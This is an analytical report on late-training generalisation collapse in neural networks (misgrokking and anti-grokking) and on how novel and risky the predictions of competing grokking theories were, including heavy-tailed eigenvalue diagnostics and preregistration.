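A network can lose its test accuracy late in training even if nobody changes its data, unlike in ungrokking, which requires a smaller training set. Researchers have described two such collapses, misgrokking and anti-grokking. In both, training accuracy stays perfect while test accuracy falls to around 50%. Lyu and colleagues derived misgrokking from a theorem and then built a dataset to produce it. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (Prakash and Martin, 2025) reported anti-grokking in a familiar grokking experiment run for ten million steps.

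### An early solution and a late one

Lyu and colleagues start from the setup in *Omnigrok*, which combines large initial weights with a little weight decay. They prove that such a network stays at one solution for a long time and then moves quickly towards another. The network groks if the early solution generalises badly and the late one generalises well. In the reverse case, it generalises early and later stops generalising.

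The early solution, called the kernel solution, is the one that the linear model of lazy training, which has fixed features, would reach. With large starting weights, the network trains lazily, fitting its data while the direction of its weights barely changes.

In classification, the late solution is the one with the largest margin. Consider a network that gives each example a score, positive for one class and negative for the other. For a given weight norm, the margin is the distance between zero and the score of the training example closest to being misclassified. Maximising the margin amounts to finding the weights with the smallest norm that give every training example a score of at least 1 with the correct sign. For tasks with numerical answers, the late solution is the set of weights with the smallest norm that fits the training data.

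The change comes at about the time when weight decay has shrunk the scale of the starting weights from α to 1:

t = (1/λ) ln α

With α = 10 and λ = 0.001, that is at about t = 2,300. According to the theorem, the network still gives the kernel solution's answers 10% before this time, and reaches a solution of the late kind at some point within the 10% after it. The same holds for 1% or any other fraction if α is large enough, so the change takes up a smaller share of training as α grows. The 2022 delay formula does not explain why generalisation arrives so abruptly.

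The proof for classification relies on these assumptions:

- The network is homogeneous, and its output varies smoothly with its weights. ReLU networks meet the first condition but not the second.
- The network outputs zero for every input at the start.
- The linear model can separate the two classes of training examples.
- Training proceeds in infinitely small steps, and α grows without limit while λ shrinks as a power of α.

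Lyu and colleagues prove a weaker result for the late phase than for the early phase. They prove only that the network reaches a point satisfying certain conditions that the largest-margin solution must satisfy, but that other solutions can satisfy too.

### A network simple enough to work by hand

To show what the two solutions look like, Lyu and colleagues use a diagonal linear network. It has two parameters, u and v, for each input number x, and its output is

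f(x) = Σₖ (uₖ² − vₖ²)xₖ

The network is therefore a linear classifier that gives input k the weight wₖ = uₖ² − vₖ². Every u and v starts at α, so all the w's start at zero.

Early in training, u and v are still close to some large shared value s. If training raises u by a small amount a and lowers v by the same amount, then

w = (s + a)² − (s − a)² = 4sa

The weight w is proportional to the change a. The network fits its data with the smallest possible sum of squared changes, so the sum of squared weights is also as small as possible. This solution has the largest L2 margin.

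Once weight decay has shrunk s, the penalty on u² + v² starts to matter. For a given w, this penalty is smallest when either u or v is zero, and it is then proportional to the absolute value of w. Training therefore moves towards the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, or equivalently the largest L1 margin. This solution concentrates its weight on a few inputs, whereas an L2 solution spreads it over many.

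Take a single training example, the input (2, 1, 1), which belongs to the positive class, and a test example, (1, −2, −1):

| | Early weights (1/3, 1/6, 1/6) | Late weights (1/2, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the training example | 1 | 1 |
| Score on the test example | −1/6 | 1/2 |

If the true rule is the sign of the first number, the test example is positive, so the early weights get it wrong and the late weights get it right, as in grokking. If the true rule is the sign of the sum, the test example is negative and the network goes from right to wrong. The training example is positive under both rules, so the training data don't distinguish the two cases.

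### Grokking and misgrokking from the same network

In the grokking experiment, each input was a list of 100,000 numbers, all either 1 or −1, and only three of them determined the class. The network had just 256 training examples. It fitted them quickly and generalised poorly at first, but its test accuracy later rose sharply to 100%. The L1 solution suits a sparse rule like this because the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the length of the list.

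To reverse the outcome, Lyu and colleagues drew random points, divided them with a randomly oriented plane, and moved the two groups apart to leave a gap of 25. With 32 training examples, the network soon reached 100% test accuracy. Much later, its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, no better than guessing between two classes.

The gap is wide, but it is spread thinly over all the inputs. With 100,000 inputs, for example, the push would move a typical input by only about 0.04, compared with random variation of about 1. A classifier that combines all the inputs can use the whole gap, while one that relies on a few of them does little better than guessing.

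These experiments are far from meeting the conditions of the theorem. In the grokking run, the 200,000 parameters together started with a norm of 128, so each one started at about 0.29. The logarithm of 0.29 is negative, so the formula, taken literally, puts the transition before the start of training. The formula describes how the delay grows as α increases, not when the transition happens in a particular run.

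It did better on another task, filling in a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. The early solution puts a zero in every missing entry, and the late one can recover the table because the table has a very simple structure. With α = 10, a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001, the formula gives about 230,000 steps, but the test loss dropped after roughly a million.

Lyu and colleagues also prove upper bounds on the test error for sparse rules, but these are too loose to be informative for a training set of 256 examples. For the L1 solution, the bound on the share of wrong answers is more than 3.7, though that share can never exceed 1. Bringing the bound below one half would take at least 14,000 examples. The theory explains why the network should grok, but the 100% accuracy is an experimental result.

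### How risky is a prediction that someone builds to order?

Lyu and colleagues say they used the theorem to construct the misgrokking example, so the result has use novelty. It also seems to have temporal novelty, because they present it as a new phenomenon.

Similar results were already known, however. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) had studied how the initialisation scale and the accuracy of training determine whether such networks favour an L2 or an L1 solution. Jason Lee worked on both papers. Anyone familiar with the earlier one could have worked out that, on data suited to the L2 solution, test accuracy would fall later in training. The 2023 paper mainly added weight decay and a proof that the change between solutions is sharp.

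The prediction was not very risky. If the mathematics is right, the experiment could fail only because real training differs from idealised training. If it had failed, the researchers could have enlarged the starting weights or widened the gap and kept the theorem. They also chose the data, the network and the amount of weight decay to make the effect appear.

Rival theories would have predicted much the same thing. On the weight-norm account, weight decay can make a network learn a rule and then lose it, as in the earlier model with two weights. On the textbook view of overfitting, training for too long lowers test accuracy, although this view does not imply a sudden drop long after the network has fitted its data. Misgrokking is therefore weak evidence for Lyu and colleagues' theory over these alternatives.

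The experiment is more useful as a counterexample to the idea that long training with weight decay always improves generalisation. The same network and the same kind of training can lead to grokking or misgrokking, depending on whether the network's late solution happens to suit the data.

A riskier prediction would concern data that wasn't designed to produce misgrokking. Researchers could calculate the kernel solution for many existing image or text datasets, find those where it generalises better than the large-margin solution, and predict, before training, that ordinary networks will misgrok on them.

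### Ten million steps on handwritten digits

Prakash and Martin closely followed the MNIST experiment in *Omnigrok*, with 1,000 images and initial weights eight times their standard size, but they turned off weight decay and trained for far longer than usual. Test accuracy peaked at around one million steps. By ten million steps, it had fallen to about 50%, while training accuracy remained perfect and the weight norm kept rising.

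*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, their extended 2026 paper, adds two more cases. When they reran the digit experiment with initial weights four times the standard size, average test accuracy fell from 89% to 62%. For a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 113, it fell from 97% to 68%. The abstract exaggerates when it describes test accuracy as collapsing "back to chance". Guessing is right 10% of the time for digits and less than 1% of the time for addition, so all these networks kept much of what they had learned.

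Weight decay has opposite effects in the two kinds of collapse. In misgrokking, it drives the network away from the solution that generalises. In Prakash and Martin's digit experiment, which showed anti-grokking, a weight decay of 0.01 largely prevented the collapse, and test accuracy fell only slightly before levelling off near its peak.

Anti-grokking is therefore unlikely to be the same phenomenon as misgrokking. Networks can also move towards large margins without weight decay, but only extremely slowly. When Lyu and colleagues trained a network on modular addition without weight decay, raising the learning rate as the loss fell, test accuracy climbed gradually between times of about 10¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Such a slow drift could hardly cause a collapse within ten million ordinary steps.

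The digit network also used squared error, which no longer changes the weights once the outputs match their targets. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), which describes grokking as fitting the data and then slowly reducing the weight norm, reports no known cases of grokking on regression tasks without weight decay. Prakash and Martin's result is not a direct counterexample, because sorting digits is a classification task, but something other than a shrinking norm must have caused both the rise and the fall in test accuracy.

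The optimiser is one possible cause of the collapse, because Thilak and colleagues' slingshots also occur in long runs without weight decay. Raising ε, which suppressed the slingshots, would be a simple way to test this.

### The heavy-tailed account

Prakash and Martin interpret the collapse using heavy-tailed self-regularisation, a theory that judges a layer by the pattern of its weights, without any data. For a layer with weight matrix W and N rows, they calculate the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N. These numbers measure how strongly the layer amplifies different combinations of its inputs. In trained networks, the number of large eigenvalues often falls off roughly as a power law:

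density of eigenvalues near x ∝ x^(−a)

The papers call the exponent α, but this report calls it a to avoid confusion with the initialisation scale. A smaller exponent means more very large eigenvalues. According to the theory, a layer with an exponent above about 5 or 6 has learned little, an exponent of 2 is ideal, and one below 2 indicates overfitting.

The theory also includes a test for "correlation traps". Shuffling all the entries of a weight matrix destroys any pattern in their arrangement, and random-matrix theory gives the largest eigenvalue expected for the shuffled matrix. An eigenvalue far above that limit is a trap, which can arise when a few individual weights have become very large.

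Averaged over layers, the exponents were:

| Network | Before generalising | Around peak accuracy | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, weights scaled by 8 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Digits, weights scaled by 4 | 6.4 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Modular addition | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

### Did the theory predict the collapse?

The 2025 paper presents anti-grokking as a discovery made by training for longer. It says that one or more layers overfit "in some yet undetermined way", wording that researchers would not normally use for a result they had derived in advance. The 2026 paper, by contrast, says that traps accompany the collapse "exactly as predicted by theory", and that the theory predicts that traps will cause something like anti-grokking.

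Martin and Hinrichs (2025) set out the theory in *SETOL*, which Prakash and Martin's first paper had already cited as a draft. It links exponents below 2 and correlation traps to poor generalisation. In one experiment, Martin and Hinrichs raised the learning rate of a small network to 32 times its normal value. The exponent of the main layer fell below 2 and test accuracy dropped. Very small training batches had the same effect. But they only conjecture that such layers are linked to overfitting, and they say that traps may not all be harmful.

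The theory describes what a damaged layer should look like, but it doesn't predict when damage will occur. It doesn't imply that a network trained for ten million steps without weight decay will develop traps, or that its test accuracy will then fall to 50%. The collapse is therefore best regarded as an observation that Prakash and Martin interpreted afterwards. They do deserve some credit for the threshold of 2, because it came from earlier work on other networks and was not chosen to fit these runs.

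### Did the exponent give any warning?

The 2025 paper calls the exponent an early warning and says that its fall below 2 "directly precedes and coincides with" the drop in accuracy. The 2026 paper still uses the phrase "early warning", but places the same fall "just after" the drop. It also demotes the exponent to a secondary signal and makes correlation traps the primary one. If the exponent falls below 2 only after accuracy drops, it can't give early warning of the collapse, though it may help diagnose it.

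The rerun with smaller initial weights was a fair test of the exponent as a diagnosis, and the result supported it, since both layers ended well below 2. Modular addition was a harder test because the task and the network were different. There the exponent rose during the collapse instead of falling, from 2.0 to 3.9, which was almost back to its value before the network had generalised. The first paper had said that only the exponent could distinguish all three phases, but in this network it did not distinguish the first from the last.

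The individual layers fit the theory even less well. At peak accuracy, when the transformer was getting 97% of unseen sums right, four of its eight layers had exponents below 2, the supposed sign of overfitting. After the collapse, no layer had an exponent below 2. Prakash and Martin reply that this network overfits in every phase, and that a rise above 2 indicates catastrophic forgetting. They also caution that traps can make the exponent unreliable. These explanations may be right, but if a departure from 2 in either direction counts as support for the theory, the theory has ruled out much less.

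Traps are a more reliable sign of collapse. In the 2026 results, all three networks had no traps at peak accuracy and several after the collapse. But the 2025 paper lists one trap in each layer of the original digit network at peak accuracy, where the 2026 paper lists none. The run with weight decay also had traps, two in the first layer and one in the second, even though its accuracy barely fell. The averages without weight decay were 7.5 and 1. The presence of traps therefore doesn't show that a network has collapsed, though their number might.

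Prakash and Martin found clearer evidence of what went wrong by looking inside the networks. In the digit network, the strongest pattern in the first layer changed from a smooth ring at peak accuracy to a shape resembling an 8, which suggests that the layer had begun to store particular examples. In the transformer, the frequencies used by the addition rule accounted for about 89% of the embedding's strength at peak accuracy but only 12% after the collapse. Yet the outputs followed those frequencies more strongly than before. The network seems to have kept the rule but obscured it with other signals, whereas in ungrokking, memorised answers take over from the rule.

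No one in these experiments used the exponent or the traps to predict a collapse before it happened. For the rerun, Prakash and Martin averaged the measurements within each phase of training, so their results cannot show whether either signal comes early enough to be useful. They also report an unusual number of layers with exponents below 2 in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two language models from OpenAI, and suggest that this may harm the models in unpredictable ways. Martin and Hinrichs found a few such layers in Llama-65b, an older model from Meta. All three are working language models, so a low exponent in some layers is compatible with useful performance.

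## How novel and how risky the predictions were, compared

Misgrokking followed from a theorem and was probably less surprising than anti-grokking, which nobody predicted. A prediction can be new and correct without being risky, so it helps to ask the same four questions about every case.

| Result | Was it unknown? | Was it left out of the theory's construction? | Did the theory require it? | Was it likely on rival views? |
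|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grokking on MNIST from large initial weights | Yes, though large weights already had a bad name | Partly: the loss curves on MNIST came first | Loosely: the theory set no scale or dataset size | Partly: a poor start was likely, a long plateau less so |
| Delay inversely proportional to weight decay | Partly: the law was known for ordinary training | Probably: it follows from how decay shrinks weights | Yes: the formula fixes the relationship | Very: any theory driven by decay implies it |
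| Grokking on other small tasks | Yes, for those tasks | Yes: the idea came from modular addition | Loosely: a search found the training-set size | Fairly: scarce data already led to grokking |
| Model-wise grokking | Yes, though double descent over size was known | Apparently | Loosely: no sizes or gap specified | Fairly: a fixed training budget can produce it |
| Only memorising gets less efficient with more data (P1) | Yes, as a measurement | Partly: related measurements shaped the theory | Yes: it is the theory's premise | Fairly: more random answers need larger weights |
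| Ungrokking below a threshold (P2) | Yes, though forgetting was well known | Apparently | Mostly: training also needs a path back to memorising | Partly: forgetting usually involves new data |
| Weight decay does not affect final accuracy after ungrokking (P3) | Yes | Apparently | Yes, within a reasonable range of weight decay | Not very: decay affects most other things about grokking |
| Semi-grokking (P4) | Yes | Apparently | No: the theory also allows all-or-nothing outcomes | Partly: some rivals allow middling accuracy |
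| Misgrokking | Yes, though its ingredients were known | Yes: the theorem came first | Yes, on data built for the purpose | Fairly: weight decay can favour the wrong solution |
| Anti-grokking | Yes | No: the explanation came afterwards | No | Unclear: no rival had addressed it |

Nearly all the results were new, so the predictions differ mainly in how surprising they were and how firmly the theory made them. The inverse law was a firm prediction, but one that almost everyone would have made. Semi-grokking was more surprising, though the theory did not require it. P3 best combines surprise with firmness.

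Some rough guesses show how much this matters. Suppose each theory starts with a probability of 0.2. If the inverse law had a 0.9 chance of holding under its theory and a 0.7 chance otherwise, confirming it raises that theory's probability only to 0.24. If semi-grokking had a 0.5 chance of occurring under the efficiency theory and a 0.2 chance otherwise, observing it raises that theory's probability to 0.38. For P3 alone, with chances of 0.8 and 0.2, the efficiency theory's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.50.

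### What the rival theories implied

The guesses for P(E | not T) depend on what other theories implied. A reader raised this in an online discussion of the paper by Varma and colleagues, asking which rival theories could have predicted the same four results. Shah went through them one by one:

| Rival theory | P1 | Ungrokking | Semi-grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow representation learning | No implication | Implies the opposite | No implication |
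| Large initial weights | No implication | No implication | None, or the opposite if initial scale is all that matters |
| Slingshots | No implication | No implication | No implication |
| Random walk that can leave a good solution | No implication | Implies it even if the data stay the same | Not discussed |
| Random walk that cannot leave | No implication | Implies the opposite | Implies the opposite |

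In notes on his website titled *grokking review*, *Omnigrok*'s first author, Ziming Liu, describes all theories of grokking as sharing a picture in which some force moves the network from memorising to generalising. He says the theories differ over what the force is and what separates the two kinds of solution. Ungrokking depends on what could reverse the force, which most of the theories had no reason to discuss.

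Shah's table is somewhat too harsh on the rival theories, though. He thought representation learning implied the opposite of ungrokking because the network already has a good representation when the dataset shrinks. On AXRP, Varma called representation learning and ungrokking only "a little bit incompatible", which seems more accurate. In Liu, Kitouni and colleagues' theory, many arrangements of the embeddings fit a small training set equally well, so nothing pushes the network out of the orderly arrangement or keeps it there.

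The random-walk theory could also explain ungrokking in a way that Shah left out. With fewer training examples, more weight settings have zero training loss, so a walk that could hardly leave the general solution before might wander away from it. That would produce ungrokking on small subsets but not on the original data. This argument gives no reason to expect the network to end up in the same place regardless of weight decay.

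The weight-norm theory comes closest to predicting ungrokking. Suppose the true rule for the earlier model with two weights is to double x₁ and ignore x₂. If the model trains on the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0), which both have the answer 2, only the weights (2, 0) fit. If the second example is then removed, any two weights that sum to 2 fit the first one, and weight decay slowly moves the model to the pair with the smallest norm, (1, 1). Its answer for (1, 0) falls from 2 to 1. As long as the decay is weak, its strength affects how long this takes but hardly affects the final answer.

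A theory based on weight norm can produce both ungrokking and P3 if memorising a few examples takes a smaller norm than applying the rule. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark did not draw this conclusion in 2022, though it is much easier to draw once the result is known. Varma and colleagues deserve credit for adding the missing assumption and working out what followed. But P3 is better evidence against slingshots and random walks than against the weight-norm theory, which is closely related to their own.

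Shah also thought that semi-grokking would be hard to explain with Pope's account, in which small circuits gradually merge into general ones. It isn't obvious why, since partly merged circuits might well get only some of the unseen examples right.

### Relative likelihoods and partial hypotheses

The reader had asked about rival theories because "relative likelihoods are what matters for updates". Shah disagreed with the view of science behind the question. He wrote that people with limited time and computing power work with partial hypotheses, which make predictions about a few questions and none about the rest. The reader had assumed that a theory should lose credit for making no prediction, but accepted that its implications might not have been worked out yet. Shah said this was what he meant, and agreed that it is useful to know where a theory has no implications.

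Both points can be right. If a theory implies nothing about a result, someone who believes the theory still gives the result some probability, based on everything else they know. That is the probability to use in Bayes' theorem.

Suppose the efficiency theory and its four rivals each start at 0.2, and exactly one of them is right. Follow Shah in giving ungrokking a low probability, say 0.05, under representation learning and the random walk, and give it 0.9 under the efficiency theory. The other two have no implications, so the result depends on what their supporters would have expected anyway:

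| Background expectation of ungrokking | Efficiency theory afterwards | Each theory with no implication |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

In the second row, the theories that implied nothing gain support because two of their competitors did badly. The efficiency theory still gains the most, but the size of its gain depends on the background expectation. The calculation is also too simple, because grokking has at least two possible causes and more than one of these theories may be right.

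Varma's account of peer review gives some evidence about that expectation. He said on AXRP that reviewers asked so many questions about how ungrokking differed from catastrophic forgetting that a newer version of the paper has a section on the difference. The reviewers evidently saw the two as similar, but they had already read about the result and might not have predicted it themselves.

The efficiency theory also has gaps. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, asked whether it could explain elastic weight consolidation, a method of reducing forgetting that slows changes to the weights an earlier task relied on. This would have been a good test of use novelty, because the method was well known and had apparently played no part in building the theory. Varma answered that the theory did not directly explain it. The method seems to assume that different circuits use different weights, and the theory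 does not describe where circuits are.

### Fitting the MNIST result into the efficiency theory

Varma and colleagues published their theory eleven months after Liu, Michaud and Tegmark reported grokking on MNIST, so they had to explain that result after the fact. They call the result "consistent with" their theory. They expect image tasks to have general circuits that are more efficient than memorising, which gives two of their three ingredients for grokking. The third is that the general circuit develops slowly, which large initial weights would cause. Shah gave the same explanation online, but called it speculation and said he still didn't know why large weights would have that effect.

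This is a clear case of accommodation, because the theory doesn't specify what makes a general circuit slow to develop and would have fit the opposite result equally well. If the MNIST networks had generalised at once, the explanation would have been that large weights do not slow the general circuit. Varma and colleagues also expect something other than large initial weights to cause the slow development in arithmetic, so the theory now attributes its third ingredient to two different causes without explaining either.

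The main MNIST experiment also used squared error, which gives the outputs fixed targets. If two circuits both reach those targets, the more efficient one is the one with the smaller norm. The efficiency theory is therefore hard to tell apart from the weight-norm theory in this experiment.

The explanation may still be right, and the paper discusses the result under related work instead of counting it as a success. The explanation could also lead to a real prediction. If it is right, a digit network that has grokked should lose much of its accuracy when trained further on few enough images, and the number at which this happens should not depend on weight decay.

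The paper does the same with a concurrent study of language models, which found that transformers trained without weight decay gradually lose a mechanism for learning from examples in their input, while those trained with it keep the mechanism. Varma and colleagues suggest that the mechanism is a general circuit and that weight decay favours it because it is efficient. They present this as a hypothesis and did not test it.

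### Which came first, the theory or the experiment?

No preregistration or public forecast seems to exist for any of the main predictions. This was normal for the field. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, notes that AI research venues do not require preregistration and argues that they should. The order of prediction and observation therefore has to come from the researchers' own accounts.

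Shah's 2021 newsletter, which appeared almost two years before the circuit-efficiency paper, is the closest thing to a dated forecast. In it, Shah guessed that memorising produces less confident answers than the general solution, but he said nothing about removing data. In 2023, he thought he had been right about confidence and about the absence of circuits between memorising and the general solution, but wrong about the random walk. The claim about circuits is debatable, because his own group explains temporary plateaus by a series of increasingly efficient rules.

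The measurements that helped Varma and colleagues form their theory count mainly against the use novelty of P1. They came from networks as they grokked, so they would not have shown what happens when a grokked network loses most of its data. Nothing in the paper suggests that Varma and colleagues had seen ungrokking before they predicted it, but the paper doesn't describe the order of the work in enough detail to rule this out.

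When Filan asked whether weaker weight decay should slow grokking, Varma said that the theory implied it, but called it a "retrodiction" because Power and colleagues' results had come first. The theory also implies that weaker weight decay should slow ungrokking, which nobody had observed. Varma was fairly sure that he remembered seeing this in their experiments, but it isn't in the paper.

For MNIST, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark acknowledge that they measured the loss curves first and that the set-up seemed a bit artificial. They claim to identify "the cause" of grokking in one version of their abstract and "a cause" in the conference version. The first claim is much riskier, because a single case of grokking with a rising norm would refute it, whereas no number of such cases would necessarily refute the second.

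### Missing failures and new names

Researchers seldom publish predictions that fail. Suppose a false theory has five independent testable implications, each with a 0.3 chance of being true anyway. The chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If the researchers report only their successes, readers will usually see a confirmed prediction.

Shah cited the efficiency theory's failed power law as one of the quantitative predictions his group had tried that "fell pretty flat". He said he had learned not to attempt such predictions yet.

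Li and Sreedhar kept a more complete record. They committed their predictions to version control in advance, along with conditions under which a whole group of predictions would count as a serious failure. Of the seven groups with such conditions, two met the conditions for failure. About 65% of the predictions they could score succeeded. If each of a theory's predictions had that chance, four out of four would succeed about one time in six, so four successes in a row are not suspicious on their own. But the grokking papers don't report how many predictions their authors tried.

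Selection also affects the field as a whole, because people remember a theory of grokking as predictive only if its predictions came true.

Ungrokking appeared reliably, while semi-grokking was rare and may have been temporary. But their names also make them sound like the same kind of discovery, and Xu and colleagues list them together as phenomena that the 2023 paper discovered. P3, the riskiest prediction, never got a name and so rarely appears in summaries.

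Results called grokking can also have different causes. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes transformers trained to combine two facts, such as who a person's mother is and who employs her. One network's accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but it did not reach its answers by working out the intermediate fact. The paper calls this "fake" grokking and reports that such a network was worse at transferring its ability to new knowledge. A late rise in test accuracy therefore confirms a prediction about the shape of the curve, but not necessarily one about the mechanism. This matters for MNIST, because researchers still disagree about whether the delay there has the same cause as in arithmetic.

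### Is grokking worth explaining?

Even a risky prediction may concern something unimportant. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that grokking is a surprising edge case that hardly ever appears in practical applications. They had repeated the MNIST experiment a year earlier, and they regard it as synthetic because it needs greatly enlarged initial weights. They argue that explaining such an effect in isolation may be no more useful than solving a puzzle, and that the work is worthwhile only if it improves broader theories of how networks learn.

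They illustrate the problem with a parody in which they rounded the parameters of some networks and counted the primes among them. The count tracked test performance in examples of both grokking and double descent, so one could "explain" both effects by supposing that training favours primes.

The best reply is that successful predictions separate a serious theory from the parody. Nobody could have deduced from the number of primes that a grokked network would lose its rule when trained further on a small subset of its data, or that weight decay would not affect how much it lost. Jeffares and van der Schaar would probably agree, since they say that a theory's fit to the data behind it cannot establish its value and that it must predict more broadly. They also recommend preregistration and reporting negative results. They do not object to artificial experiments as such, which they think can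 provide extreme tests of general beliefs.

This reply answers the objection that the theory was fitted to known results, but not the objection that it is narrow. Varma and colleagues tested their predictions only on modular arithmetic and permutations, and a theory can make risky, correct predictions about those tasks without applying to anything else. Some of the researchers have similar doubts. In the comments on Hobbhahn's summary, one of *Omnigrok*'s authors wrote that he would be "pretty surprised" if constraining the weight norm mattered much for training large language models. Shah said that the circuit-efficiency project had taken longer than expected and been less useful for AI alignment than his group had hoped, and that they were moving on to other work.

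Some evidence points the other way. Jeffares and van der Schaar themselves credit research on grokking with exposing the rounding errors in softmax that Prieto and colleagues fixed. Li and Sreedhar found that public language models lost the pronoun rule, which suggests that late losses of ability are not confined to toy tasks, although it doesn't support the circuit-efficiency theory.

### Standards for prediction in 2026

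*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, by Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), including *Omnigrok* co-author Eric Michaud, lists seven properties a mature theory should have. Three bear directly on the grokking predictions: the theory should make unambiguous quantitative statements, be supported by simple and repeatable measurements, and be explicit about where it stops working.

Most of the grokking predictions fall short on the first point because they give the direction or existence of an effect, but not its size. The delay formula does better, although it is among the least risky predictions in the table. A quantitative prediction is usually riskier than a qualitative one, but not if everyone expects the same quantity. In describing a predictive theory, Simon and colleagues also do not mention whether the prediction comes before the measurement, so their description alone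 would not distinguish prediction from accommodation.

They expect a theory of realistic deep learning to break down in many small or handcrafted cases, and consider this acceptable. Grokking on a 113 × 113 addition table could easily be one of those cases. If so, whether a theory that worked on large networks could also explain this case would matter little in judging the theory.

Bi and colleagues object that researchers commonly call grokking a phase transition without offering a test that could prove the claim wrong. Near the threshold, their own test favoured a sharp transition by 16.8 on the usual scale of the Akaike criterion, where values are twice as large as on the scale used for the earlier score. They leave open what type of transition it is.

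*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) sets its formula's constants using 10 runs at one combination of learning rate, weight decay and modulus, and tests the formula on 46 runs with other settings, including different learning rates, moduli and network types. The paper also distinguishes a version of the formula that needs the norm after grokking, which nobody can know in advance, from one that substitutes a value taken from the first 10 runs. Only the second version could forecast a delay. Keeping the two groups separate prevents the test runs from shaping the constants, as Hitchcock and Sober would want, but the inverse law was already familiar by then.

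Preregistration would go further. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that experiments that cost almost nothing to run need it more, because cost no longer discourages researchers from trying many versions until one works. The paper is responding to critics who doubt that preregistration helps with such experiments. Its argument is about AI agents, but it applies equally well to small networks that grok.

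Registering a plan doesn't guarantee a useful test, however. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* reports a preregistered study in which the researchers did not save the networks at the points in training that their plan required, and never analysed a key control at matching times. They later ran simulations, which showed that the planned statistic could not have detected any of the simulated differences. They concluded that the method was invalid for the question they had registered, which readers can check against the original plan.
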